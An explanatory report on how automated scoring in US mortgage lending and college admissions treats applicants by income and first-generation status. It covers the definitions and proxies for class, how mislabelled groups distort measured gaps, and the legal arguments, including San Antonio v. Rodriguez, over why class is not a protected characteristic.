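# Fairness Across Income and First-Generation Groups in Automated Lending and Admissions

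## How lenders and colleges use models to decide

When someone in the United States applies for a mortgage, a personal loan or a place at college, a computer program often scores part of the application before anyone makes a decision. The program is usually a statistical model, a formula whose weights are calculated from the records of earlier applicants. Some newer programs are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can grade an essay or summarise a letter of recommendation. Most legal rules on fair scoring concern traits such as race and sex, and anti-discrimination law mostly leaves out family income and whether an applicant's parents finished college.

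### One mortgage application

Suppose a couple want to buy a house. Their lender collects their pay records, bank statements, credit report and details of the property, and has to confirm that all of it is accurate. The lender may well want to sell the loan to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, so it sends the file to Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated underwriting program.

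Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the factors that its automated underwriting system, Desktop Underwriter, uses to assess a loan. The credit report supplies the length of the borrowers' credit history, late payments, instalment loans, how much of their card limits they use, bankruptcies and foreclosures, non-medical debts in collection, and recent applications for credit. The rest of the file supplies the down payment, savings, the purpose and length of the loan, the type of property, and the ratio of debts to income. The list does not include race, sex or parents' schooling. Income counts mainly through the debt-to-income ratio, while savings count directly. A bigger down payment or more money left in the bank after closing lowers the estimated risk, and either can offset a weakness elsewhere in the file.

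DU uses these factors to estimate what Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) calls "the probability of future serious delinquency", which is roughly the chance that the couple will fall months behind on their payments. This is the model's prediction target. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn that probability into a decision. If the threshold were 5% (an invented figure), an application with an estimated risk of 4% would pass and one at 6% would not. DU returns its result as a recommendation. "Approve/Eligible" means that the risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's other rules, while "Refer with Caution" means that DU does not recommend approval.

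The lender still has to approve or decline the loan, and it remains responsible for judging the risk. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* also allows a lender to consider manual underwriting when serious errors in a credit report have led the automated system to return a "Refer with Caution" recommendation.

Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) requires a credit score for most of the loans the company buys, so applicants with little or no borrowing history need to be assessed another way. For some of them, the lender can submit twelve months of bank data instead. DU, Fannie Mae's underwriting software, then checks the data for steady cash flow and for rent payments of at least $300 a month. Fannie Mae uses these findings only to improve an assessment.

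Smaller loans can be processed with less human attention. Upstart, whose models score personal, car and home loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, said in February 2026 that over 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. The company has a commercial interest in sorting risks more finely, and told shareholders in its *2025 Annual Report* that better models let it approve more customers for more products.

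### One college application

Virginia Tech, a public university, has described its system in unusual detail. It received a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, for a class of about 7,000. Each applicant writes four short essays. Until fall 2025, two people read and scored every essay, and a third stepped in only if their scores differed by more than four points. Now, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one language model score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points.

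If a human reader at Virginia Tech gives an essay a 9, a second person reads it if the model gives it a 6, but not if the model gives it an 8. Admissions staff then weigh the essays with the rest of the file, and the university says that only people make the final decision.

Unlike the threshold in the mortgage case, this one determines which essays get another human reading, not who gets in. The model's role is therefore modest, but it could still repeat past readers' biases. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reported for the Associated Press that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If past readers tended to undervalue a certain kind of essay, the model may well have learned to do the same. When a human reader and the model both undervalue an essay, their scores will not disagree,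 so the essay will not get another reading. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, though the FAQs give no figures.

Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at the university, told Gecker that the model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person takes an average of two minutes per essay. He said the model would save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

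Many colleges also admit some students by a simpler automatic method that needs no AI. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a College Board survey of four-year colleges, found that 38% of respondents reported using an institutional formula for at least some applicants. The figure was 67% at larger public colleges that admit 40% or more of their applicants. Another 35% of all respondents admitted some students automatically for meeting criteria set by the state or university system. These rules are the closest equivalent in admissions to a lender's cut-off. Holistic review, in which readers weigh grades alongside essays, activities and personal circumstances, was more common, with 88% of respondents using it for at least some applicants.

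Most colleges accept most applicants. Klasik (2025) reports in *College Admissions* that the three most competitive categories of college make up 21% of institutions and 11% of enrolments. An essay score cannot change many decisions at a college that admits nearly everyone.

### What the models learn to predict

Lending models predict whether a borrower will repay, an outcome the lender can later observe. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) describe underwriting as this kind of prediction in *Modernizing Fair Lending* and point out that lenders approve some borrowers who will default and turn away some applicants who would have repaid.

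A college can train an admissions model to predict different things. It can train the model to reproduce the scores its application readers give, as Virginia Tech in effect did, or train it on past decisions to admit or reject. It can also try to predict how well a student will do after arriving, a use that *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2021) includes among its examples of automated decision-making.

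Whether a model is trained on readers' marks or on later grades matters a good deal for applicants from poorer families. If a college's readers have for years given lower marks to essays about a supermarket job than to equally good essays about a summer in a laboratory, a model trained on those marks will learn to do the same. It will look accurate when tested against the readers' marks, and nothing in the data can reveal that the readers were wrong. A model trained on later grades could reveal it, if the college had admitted enough of the supermarket workers to see how they did.

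One problem with predicting outcomes is that a college or lender sees them only for the people it accepted. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, has advised colleges against tools that claim to predict social outcomes, partly for this reason. "We don't know how somebody would have done who you didn't admit," she said in NYU's *Should colleges use AI in admissions?* Lenders have the same problem with applicants they decline, though a declined applicant may get a loan elsewhere and leave a repayment record that other lenders can see.

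Money also affects the outcomes these models predict. A student who works twenty hours a week may earn lower grades than an equally able classmate who does not have to. A borrower with no savings is more likely to miss payments after losing a job. A model that predicts these outcomes correctly will give both people worse scores, but its accuracy does not settle whether those scores are fair.

Language models can also affect admissions decisions without predicting grades or scoring applicants. Stony Brook University in New York has been testing AI tools that summarise essays and recommendation letters and point out things an admissions officer should consider, such as an illness or a parent's death, according to Gecker. If a summary leaves out a hardship, the person deciding may never learn of it.

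### How widely lenders and colleges use them

Automated scoring is common in mortgage lending. Fannie Mae lets lenders underwrite by hand, but it uses its Desktop Underwriter (DU) software as the standard for assessing the delinquency risk of every mortgage it buys.

How much of this counts as artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the definition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the label arguably covers some regression techniques that analysts have used for decades. GAO found financial institutions using AI to judge creditworthiness, sometimes with "alternative data" such as rent and utility payments for people who have no credit score. Most of these systems used machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by finding patterns in data. Generative AI, which produces text, was rarer,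 and institutions mostly had their own staff use it for tasks such as answering questions about company policy or summarising customer calls. Firms told GAO that they were more cautious where they needed to explain a result or could not tell how the rules would apply. Lenders need to be able to say why they turned someone down, which helps explain why they have adopted language models more slowly for credit decisions than for back-office work.

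Colleges that use models are harder to count than lenders that do. The best figures come from the College Board survey that Bloem and colleagues ran in July 2025, which asked about the admissions cycle that had just ended.

| Use of AI in admissions, 2024–25 cycle | Colleges using it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 33% |
| Recruitment and outreach | 18% |
| Statistical enrolment analysis | 13% |
| Sorting and processing applications | 5% |
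| Qualitative analysis of written materials | 3% |
| Automated scoring of written materials | 1% |

Fewer than 280 colleges answered these questions, so the 1% that scored essays automatically amounts to about three colleges. Many more colleges were considering these tools than using them, with 16% considering automated scoring and 19% considering qualitative analysis. The survey also predates the essay reader that Virginia Tech introduced that autumn, so the true figures for late 2026 are probably higher.

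An older, widely repeated figure conflicts with this. In 2023 the website Intelligent.com polled 399 education professionals and reported, in *8 in 10 Colleges Will Use AI in Admissions by 2024* (2023), that half of admissions departments already used AI. About a fifth of the respondents worked at private high schools, where reported use was 79%. Among respondents from higher education, the share was roughly two in five. The poll asked about AI in admissions generally, which may include chatbots and mailing lists, so it is poor evidence of how many colleges use a model to evaluate applicants.

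Press reports since then have described individual cases. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill drew angry responses in January 2025 after its student newspaper reported that the university used AI to evaluate the grammar and style of essays. Gecker found that the university's website now describes the results as "data points" for human evaluators. The California Institute of Technology was introducing a chatbot that interviews applicants on video about research they submit, with faculty reviewing the recordings. Georgia Tech was testing a tool to find low-income students who may not know they qualify for Pell Grants, the main federal grant for such students. Bloomberg's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) described admissions departments across the country turning to AI for essays and transcripts. *With little oversight, colleges are using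 AI to handle admissions work* (Carapezza, 2026) reported in November that the practice was raising concerns about privacy, transparency and equity.

In September 2026 Tim Walberg, who chairs the House Committee on Education and Workforce, asked the Government Accountability Office to find out how colleges use AI to select students and award scholarships, how common this is, and how colleges check that the results are accurate and impartial. He noted that some colleges reportedly use AI for final admissions decisions or are considering it.

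### The legal and statistical terms

*Socioeconomic status* (SES), or class for short, is a person's or family's position by income, wealth, education and occupation. Two households that each earn $70,000 can differ widely in SES if one owns its home and has two parents with degrees, while the other rents and has no parent with a degree. A *first-generation student* is one whose parents did not complete a college degree, though definitions differ on which parents and degrees count.

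A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, that the law forbids using as a reason to treat people worse. For example, a bank may not refuse a loan because the applicant is Black. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of such a trait, as when a lender charges women more than men with identical credit files. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral rule, even one adopted without a discriminatory motive, falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. An example is a minimum loan size that excludes far more Black than white applicants and serves no real business need. Caro and colleagues explain that someone bringing such a claim must first show that the policy produces a disparity for a protected group; winning it also involves asking whether a workable and less discriminatory alternative exists. How far federal law still supports such claims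 is in dispute.

A *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome a model predicts. If 95 of every 100 higher-income borrowers repay and 88 of every 100 lower-income borrowers do, the base rates are 95% and 88%. When base rates differ, a model that predicts repayment well will tend to give the lower-income group worse scores on average, even if its inputs don't include group membership.

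Neither income level nor parents' schooling is a protected characteristic in US credit or education law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, cover race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. They also protect people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law and people who receive public assistance, which is the closest ECOA comes to protecting class. The Fair Housing Act, which also applies to mortgages, adds disability and family status. In education, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 forbids sex discrimination in such programmes, with an exception for admissions to private undergraduate colleges. A lender may therefore turn down an applicant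 whose income is too low for the loan, and no federal statute forbids a college to favour applicants whose parents have degrees.

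## Income, parental education and first-generation status as group labels

An auditor needs a group label for each applicant, such as richer or poorer, to check whether a lender approves poorer applicants less often. A lender that approves 700 of 1,000 applicants may have approved 70% of both the richer and the poorer half, or 80% of one half and 60% of the other. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that without labels for everyone, an auditor may be unable to say who benefited from a change to a model and who was harmed.

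Class labels are less stable than most group labels. Two researchers can follow reasonable rules and still put the same applicant in different classes, and an applicant's class can change within a year.

### Measures of class that disagree

Income is the money a household receives over a period, and wealth is what it owns minus what it owes. Researchers also group people by parents' education, occupation and neighbourhood. These measures are correlated, but they give different results for many people, so whichever one is available may be a poor substitute for the others.

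Suppose a college applicant lives with her mother, who has a master's degree and lost her museum job last year. The household is poor, but the applicant is not a first-generation student. If her mother rents a small flat in an expensive suburb for its schools, a neighbourhood measure will class the applicant as well off. Another applicant's parents left school at 18 and built a roofing company that now earns them $400,000 a year. He is a first-generation student from a rich family. His father's occupation could be recorded as "business owner" or "roofer", depending on who fills in the form.

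Borrowers can be just as hard to classify. A retired couple with a small pension and a house they own outright have a low income but substantial wealth, while a newly qualified doctor with $250,000 of student debt has a high income but little wealth.

Data from Common App, which runs a shared application form that more than 1,100 colleges accept, suggest that many first-generation applicants do not have low incomes. Nolan, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *First-generation status in context, part four*, followed about 785,000 US applicants who planned to start college in 2017, using eligibility for an application fee waiver as a rough sign of low income. By that measure, 54% of first-generation applicants had low incomes, compared with 11% of other applicants.

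Among students without low incomes who enrolled at a four-year college, 76% of first-generation students earned a bachelor's degree within six years, compared with 88% of those with a parent who had graduated from college. A fairness test based only on income could therefore miss a disadvantage associated with parents' education.

### Who counts as first-generation

Under the federal Higher Education Act, students are first-generation if neither parent completed a bachelor's degree. If a student lived with and was supported by only one parent, only that parent's education counts. Some colleges count only students whose parents never attended college. Two-year colleges usually exclude students with a parent who has at least an associate degree. Anyone writing a definition also has to decide whether to count a stepfather's degree, a foreign degree, or one that a mother finished while her child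 was in high school.

In *First-generation status in context, part two*, Kim, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) applied eight definitions of first-generation status to the same 1,188,251 domestic Common App applicants from the 2022 season.

| A student is first-generation if... | Applicants counted | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| neither parent attended college | 304,338 | 26% |
| neither parent has an associate degree or higher | 377,354 | 32% |
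| neither parent has a bachelor's degree (the federal definition) | 442,932 | 37% |
| no living parent has a bachelor's degree | 445,402 | 37% |
| no caregiver at home has a bachelor's degree | 459,828 | 39% |
| no caregiver at home has a US bachelor's degree | 519,659 | 44% |
| no caregiver at home had a US bachelor's degree before the student's birth | 606,001 | 51% |
| fewer than two parents have a bachelor's degree | 709,850 | 60% |

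The widest definition of first-generation status covers more than twice as many applicants as the narrowest. Several definitions have arguments in their favor. A parent with a foreign degree may not know how American applications work, and a parent's recent degree has had little time to raise the family's income. Kim and colleagues do not choose among the definitions, and they calculate that the same few questions about parents would allow more than 100.

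The definition also affects how different the two groups look. Between 48% and 66% of first-generation applicants qualified for a fee waiver, depending on the definition. The average number of Advanced Placement exams (college-level tests taken in high school) that applicants passed differed between the groups by 0.41 to 0.73. A college could find a larger or smaller gap with the same model and the same applicants just by changing whose degrees it counts.

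Toutkoushian, May-Trifiletti and Clayton (2019), in *From “First in Family” to “First to Finish”*, found an even wider range in a national sample of about 7,800 students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The first-generation share ran from 22% to 76%, depending on which of four levels of parental schooling they used and whether they required that neither parent had reached it or only that at least one had not. The sample included only students who lived with two parents.

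They then looked at who had earned a bachelor's degree by 2012. The share was 34 to 42 percentage points higher among students with two college-educated parents than among those with none, depending on what counted as college-educated. After adjusting for family income, school grades and other characteristics, the researchers still found a disadvantage of 5.4 to 11.4 points under every definition.

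The federal definition of first-generation covers 54% of current undergraduates and the narrow no-college definition covers 22%, according to *Who is Included When We Say First-Generation?* (2025), an interview with Toutkoushian by IHEP, a higher-education policy institute. Most college programmes for first-generation students follow the federal definition, but Toutkoushian and colleagues found that most studies of whether these students stay and graduate used the narrow one. A college that compares its own results with that research may be comparing different groups.

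Even under a fixed definition, the first-generation label groups very different students together. *First-generation status in context, part 5* (Nolan, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) found that, among first-generation students, the six-year completion rate was 58% for those who reported a single parent with no college experience and 78% for those who reported two parents with associate degrees. Students who reported a single parent with a bachelor's degree or higher are not first-generation, but their completion rates of 70% to 76% were slightly lower than the rate for students with two associate-degree parents.

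Most of this information comes from the students themselves. FirstGen Forward's *Identifying First-generation College Students* reports, from a survey of 571 staff at 411 institutions, that 81% of the four-year institutions used application forms to identify first-generation students. In the 2022 Common App season, 12% of applicants had limited information about at least one parent, so some applicants cannot answer the questions fully. Toutkoushian told IHEP that many students are unsure whether they count as first-generation, so asking them directly can give a different result from asking about their parents' degrees.

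### Where to draw the line on income

Most fairness tests compare groups, so applying them to income means choosing a cut-off. US bank regulators class a household as low- or moderate-income (LMI) if its income is less than 80% of the median for its area. Adjusting for area makes sense if the aim is to allow for local living costs, but it means that two borrowers with the same income can have different labels. For example, a family earning $70,000 can be below the cut-off in San Francisco and well above it in rural Mississippi.

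Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, drew a very different line between groups. They used US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The records have no direct measure of wealth, so the team used capital gains, which are profits from selling assets such as shares. They called the top 5% "privileged" and everyone else "underprivileged". A model they had trained to treat men and women in the same occupation alike predicted a high income for 90% of privileged men and 24% of underprivileged men. However, the underprivileged group includes comfortable professionals as well as people in poverty.

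Where an auditor draws the line between lower and higher incomes can greatly change the measured gap in approval rates, even when the lender's decisions stay the same. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants in the poorest fifth by income and 80% in each of the other fifths. Comparing the poorest fifth with everyone else gives a gap of 40 percentage points. Comparing the richest fifth with everyone else gives a gap of only 10 points, because the other four fifths have a combined approval rate of 70%.

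One response is to choose the cut-offs from the data. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) proposes dividing a continuous trait into ranges within which people face similar levels of discrimination. The paper applies the method to skin tone, but it would also work for income. In the lending example, it should separate the poorest fifth from the rest.

Another response is to drop the cut-off and use metrics made for continuous traits. *Fair Forests* (2017) tested this with age, on German credit records and a health dataset. A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, was fairer when its designers protected age as a number than when they protected a single age threshold. It was fairer even at that threshold. Random forests, which combine many trees, did about equally well either way.

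Income also changes. A couple who earned $90,000 may earn half that after one of them loses a job. A mortgage lender asks for recent pay records and will see the drop. Federal student aid normally starts from a tax return about two years old, so a college may still list their income as $90,000 when their daughter applies. Each figure is correct for the period it covers, but one year's income is a poor measure of the conditions in which the daughter grew up.

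### Fee waivers, grants and neighbourhoods as stand-ins

Researchers who lack income figures often use eligibility for a benefit instead. Common App's fee waiver is convenient because the answer is already on the application, but students report their own eligibility and nobody has to verify it for the research. Pell Grant eligibility is calculated officially, but students who never apply for aid can be missing from the records, and Congress can change who qualifies without any family's income changing, as it did for the 2024–25 academic year.

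Both are also yes-or-no measures. A family just above the limit gets the same label as a millionaire's.

Neighbourhood measures need only an address, which lenders and colleges almost always have. But they describe an area, and the people in it differ. In the Common App data, Kim and colleagues found that only 40% to 49% of first-generation applicants lived in ZIP codes with below-median household income, depending on the definition. A college that used these ZIP codes to identify first-generation applicants would miss more than half of them. It would also include the 16% to 24% of applicants with graduate parents who lived there.

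Larger areas hide more of the differences between residents. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) links a deprivation index to census areas in California, each with at least 100,000 residents. The paper uses the index to describe regional disadvantage, which suits areas of that size, but a figure for such a large area does not reliably show whether a particular resident is poor.

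Researchers sometimes have to assume how closely a proxy matches what it stands for. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 artificial college applicants to test language models, giving each a household income and then a ZIP code. They chose to make the ZIP code's income level match the applicant's income quintile half the time, so that rate is not evidence of how often the two match in real life.

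### What lenders and colleges have on file

A lender can usually test for differences by income because it asks about income to decide whether a borrower can afford the loan. Testing for differences by race is harder, because credit card and car lenders generally may not require applicants to state their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that regulators have therefore had to estimate race from surnames and addresses.

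Unlike income, parents' education does not appear in an ordinary underwriting file, and Fannie Mae's list of risk factors does not include it. The income on file is also the borrower's, not the parents'. A surgeon's son and a cleaner's son who each earn $45,000 will look alike to a lender that records only their pay, although the surgeon may be able to cover a missed payment. Most lenders could therefore test how a model treats low-income borrowers, but not how it treats borrowers whose parents have no degree.

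Colleges often have data on income from financial aid records and on parents' education from applications, but not always for everyone. In September 2025, the Association for Institutional Research (2025), which represents college data staff, warned that institutions did not routinely collect parental education. It was responding to a proposed federal survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), which opened that December. According to the association, ACTS requires selective four-year colleges to break down applications, admissions, enrolment and aid by categories including family income, Pell eligibility and parental education.

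Alonso (2026), in *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome*, reported that only 17% of 596 responding institutions had all seven years of undergraduate admissions data that ACTS required, and 87% said that ambiguous definitions made the work harder. Some had not kept certain records of applicants who never enrolled. These gaps seriously weaken a fairness test, because those applicants include everyone the college rejected.

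### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Suppose a college admits 60% of applicants with a graduate parent and 40% of first-generation applicants, a true gap of 20 points. An auditor who does not know the parents' education uses a stand-in for it to mark some applicants as first-generation. 70% of the marked applicants are first-generation, and 80% of the unmarked applicants have a graduate parent.

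Assume for now that the errors have nothing to do with the college's decisions: among applicants of the same true class, those with wrong labels are just as likely to get in as those with right ones. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two true groups:

- Marked as first-generation: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46% admitted
- Not marked: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% admitted

The auditor measures a gap of 10 points, half the true gap. To get the general rule, let *p* be the share of marked applicants whose label is right and *q* the share of unmarked applicants whose label is right. Let *F* be the true admission rate for first-generation applicants and *G* the rate for the others.

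- Marked rate = *pF* + (1 − *p*)*G*
- Unmarked rate = *qG* + (1 − *q*)*F*
- Measured gap = unmarked rate − marked rate = (*p* + *q* − 1)(*G* − *F*)

The measured gap is the true gap, *G* − *F*, multiplied by *p* + *q* − 1. With perfect labels the multiplier is 1. If *p* and *q* add up to 1, the label carries no information and the measured gap is zero, however unfair the decisions are.

The values 0.7 and 0.8 are realistic when fee-waiver eligibility stands in for first-generation status. In the cohort that Nolan and colleagues studied in 2025, 32% of applicants were first-generation. Out of every 1,000 applicants, about 173 first-generation students and 75 others would have qualified for a waiver. An auditor who used eligibility to infer first-generation status would be correct for about 70% of those who qualified and 80% of those who didn't.

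Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved an equivalent result and applied it to training. A college whose labels have a multiplier of 0.5 must keep the measured gap below 2 points to keep the true gap below 4. To do this, the college must estimate its error rates, and noisier labels require more data. Ignoring the errors can make models less fair. In experiments in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), researchers switched a growing share of group labels at random, and the existing methods they tested produced increasingly unfair models.

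The formula fails when labelling errors are related to the decision, which is likely with many proxies for class. First-generation applicants without a fee waiver are generally better off than those with one, and may therefore have stronger applications. If fee waivers are used to identify first-generation applicants, those without one are mislabelled as children of graduates, which could raise that group's admission rate and make the gap look larger than the formula predicts.

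Chen and colleagues give an extreme example using race. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses race from neighbourhood labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and so measures a gap of 100 points. Here *p* and *q* are both 0.7, so the formula would give a gap of 16 points.

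On real mortgage applications, this kind of guessing generally overstated the racial gap, by an amount that depended heavily on how confident the auditor had to be before assigning a label. Weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to each group tended to understate the gap.

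## Why class is seldom a protected characteristic

It is hard to say who is poor or who is a first-generation student, and American judges have given this difficulty as one reason for treating wealth differently from race. Opponents of protecting class add that people can stop being poor, that it is often reasonable to ask about income, that poor people can vote for change, and that markets could not work if sellers had to ignore what buyers can afford. Several of these arguments are much stronger for income than for parents' schooling.

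### San Antonio v. Rodriguez

In 1968 a group of Mexican-American parents whose children attended school in Edgewood, a poor district of San Antonio, sued over how Texas funded its public schools. The state supplied about half the money, and each district added to it by taxing local property. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court used figures for 1967–68 to compare Edgewood with Alamo Heights, the richest district in the area.

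| | Edgewood | Alamo Heights |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable property per pupil | $5,960 | over $49,000 |
| Median family income | $4,686 | $8,001 |
| Local tax per $100 of property | $1.05 | $0.85 |
| Extra local money raised per pupil | $26 | $333 |
| Total spending per pupil | $356 | $594 |

The parents relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which judges apply with different degrees of strictness. Most laws survive if they have a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. A law that classifies people by race, which judges call a "suspect" classification, faces strict scrutiny, and the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. A lower federal court had ruled that wealth was a suspect classification too. Texas virtually conceded that its school funding could not survive strict scrutiny, so the parents would probably win if the Supreme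 Court agreed with the lower court.

The Supreme Court rejected the parents' claim by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, asked who the victims were. One possible group was people below some poverty line, but he found no evidence that the poorest Texans lived in the poorest districts. A study in Connecticut had found poor families clustered around shops and factories, which bring in a lot of property tax. Another possible group was families who were poorer than others. The parents' expert had surveyed about a tenth of Texas districts, and Powell concluded that family income and school spending rose together only among the richest and poorest districts.

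That left everyone who lived in a district with little taxable property, whatever their own income. Powell called them a "large, diverse, and amorphous class" and wrote that they had none of the usual marks of a group that needs special protection from judges, such as a history of deliberate unequal treatment or a lack of political power.

The Court had previously ruled that a state could not deny a convicted defendant a trial transcript for an appeal, or keep a candidate off the ballot, because the person could not pay. Powell read those cases as covering only people who were completely unable to pay and so got nothing at all, whereas the children of Edgewood did get an education. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out in dissent that the Court had struck down Virginia's $1.50 poll tax for all voters, including those who could easily afford it.

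The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, so *Rodriguez* does not directly govern a private bank or college. The decision also does not stop Congress from protecting class by statute. Under *Rodriguez*, judges would normally ask only whether a public university's rule that disadvantages poorer applicants is rational.

Legal scholars have criticised the *Rodriguez* decision for decades. Karst wrote in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez 411 U.S. 1 (1973)* that the Court simply wanted the subject of wealth discrimination to go away. In *The Disparate Treatment of Race and Class in Constitutional Jurisprudence*, Barnes and Chemerinsky (2009) called the Court's treatment of socioeconomic interests "shabby" and noted that scholars had been asking for reform for at least forty years.

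### People can stop being poor

Marshall himself accepted that poverty differs from race in that it "is not a permanent disability" and people may escape it. Olivier De Schutter, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty and human rights, thinks this is the main reason many countries hesitate to forbid discrimination against poor people, according to a Guardian report (Davies, 2022). The argument is that someone who can change the trait that counts against her has a remedy that a victim of racism does not have.

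In *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage*, De Schutter (2022) accepts that poverty is not a fixed identity but calls it a trap that people may find hard to leave. His earlier report on the trap for the United Nations describes how poverty passes from parents to children through health, housing, education and work. A refused loan can be part of the trap. A woman who cannot borrow to buy a car may be unable to take a better-paid job thirty miles away, and her low income will then count against her the next time she applies for a loan.

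The law does not consistently require a protected trait to be unchangeable. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, points out that people can choose their religion and choose to become pregnant, yet anti-discrimination law protects both. It also protects people whose own behaviour caused their disability. People cannot choose their zodiac signs, but an employer who hires by zodiac sign is probably breaking no discrimination law.

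Opponents have a good reply to the example of religion. The law protects a convert because she should be free to keep her new faith, but nobody wants to protect low-income people so that they can stay poor. Wachter cites the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan, who thinks the law should protect groups defined by traits that are valuable or morally irrelevant. Poverty is not valuable, so on this view the case for protecting poor people depends on whether their poverty is relevant to the decision.

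None of this does much to explain why the law leaves out parents' education. Applicants cannot control whether their parents went to college, and Marshall thought a child's lack of control mattered a great deal. He argued that treating children differently because of their school district's wealth was more serious than discrimination based on personal wealth, because the district's wealth reflected nothing about the child's abilities. He compared this treatment to penalising children whose parents were not married, which the Court had already restricted.

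### Where class begins and ends

The same applicant can count as first-generation at one college and not at another. A lender or college might reasonably ask how it can avoid mistreating a group with no agreed definition.

Justice Byron White, who also dissented in *Rodriguez*, had no difficulty defining the group. It was the parents and children of Edgewood, who wanted the same choice that Alamo Heights had to spend more on their schools. Under White's approach, a court identifies who lost out under a particular rule, which is much easier than deciding who is poor in general.

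How much the boundary matters also depends on what the law forbids. To prove disparate treatment, an applicant would need to show that a lender treated her worse because of her income. She would not need to prove that she belonged to "the poor", just as a man can complain of sex discrimination without showing that men are a disadvantaged group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers age even though age has no natural dividing line. Disparate impact is harder because it requires comparing groups, and the size of the gap between them depends on the cut-off.

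De Schutter wants laws to name "socioeconomic disadvantage" instead of "property" or "social condition", so that only disadvantaged people can use the protection. A wealthy applicant could not then sue to abolish a scholarship for poor students. But this wording makes the boundary of the group more important, because judges would have to decide who was disadvantaged enough to bring a claim. It is not obvious whether the son of a rich roofer should qualify if neither of his parents has a degree.

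### When income is a relevant reason

A bank that ignored income would lend to people who could not repay. The law generally requires US mortgage lenders to check that a borrower can repay, and income is an obvious first thing to check. Marshall likewise conceded that social legislation must often take account of people's economic status. Race, by contrast, is hardly ever a legitimate reason for a law.

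Relevance is probably the best argument against adding class to the list, but it has never been a complete defence. Wachter gives the example of an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she might become pregnant, or a person of colour because customers might object. Both refusals are illegal, even though either could make commercial sense.

Machine learning weakens the test further. A program that searches thousands of data points for patterns might find that people who like the colour green repay their loans more often. Wachter writes that "AI can make everything relevant", so a law that allowed any relevant criterion would allow nearly any criterion.

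Under a stricter test, a lender or college would check whether a piece of information still improves the prediction when added to everything else in the file, and whether it is about the applicant or about other people who resemble the applicant. In lending, income usually meets both criteria well. Parents' schooling meets them less well, and a borrower's college falls somewhere in between.

### Equal incomes, different colleges

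Ana and Ben each earn $60,000 and have the same debts and payment history. Ana went to a public college that admits nearly every applicant, and Ben went to a selective private one. Their lender notices that former students of Ana's college default more often, so it wants to charge her a higher rate.

Suppose 1,000 former students of each college have taken out loans. At Ana's college, 800 of the borrowers are low earners and 200 are high earners, and at Ben's college the numbers are reversed. Low earners default 10% of the time and high earners 2% of the time, whichever college they attended.

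- Ana's college: 800 × 10% + 200 × 2% = 84 defaults, or 8.4%
- Ben's college: 200 × 10% + 800 × 2% = 36 defaults, or 3.6%

A lender that already knows each borrower's income learns nothing more from the borrower's college, even though the college seems highly relevant. A model that includes both should therefore give the college a weight close to zero. If the lender still charges a borrower a higher rate because of her college, she pays more because her classmates earn low salaries.

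The case is harder if the gap remains among people who earn the same, with former students of Ana's college still defaulting more often than Ben's. Ana's college may then help the lender judge her own prospects, such as how secure her job is. But the gap may also exist because more of Ben's classmates have parents who can cover a missed payment, which has little to do with Ana. The lender cannot tell from repayment records alone which explanation is right.

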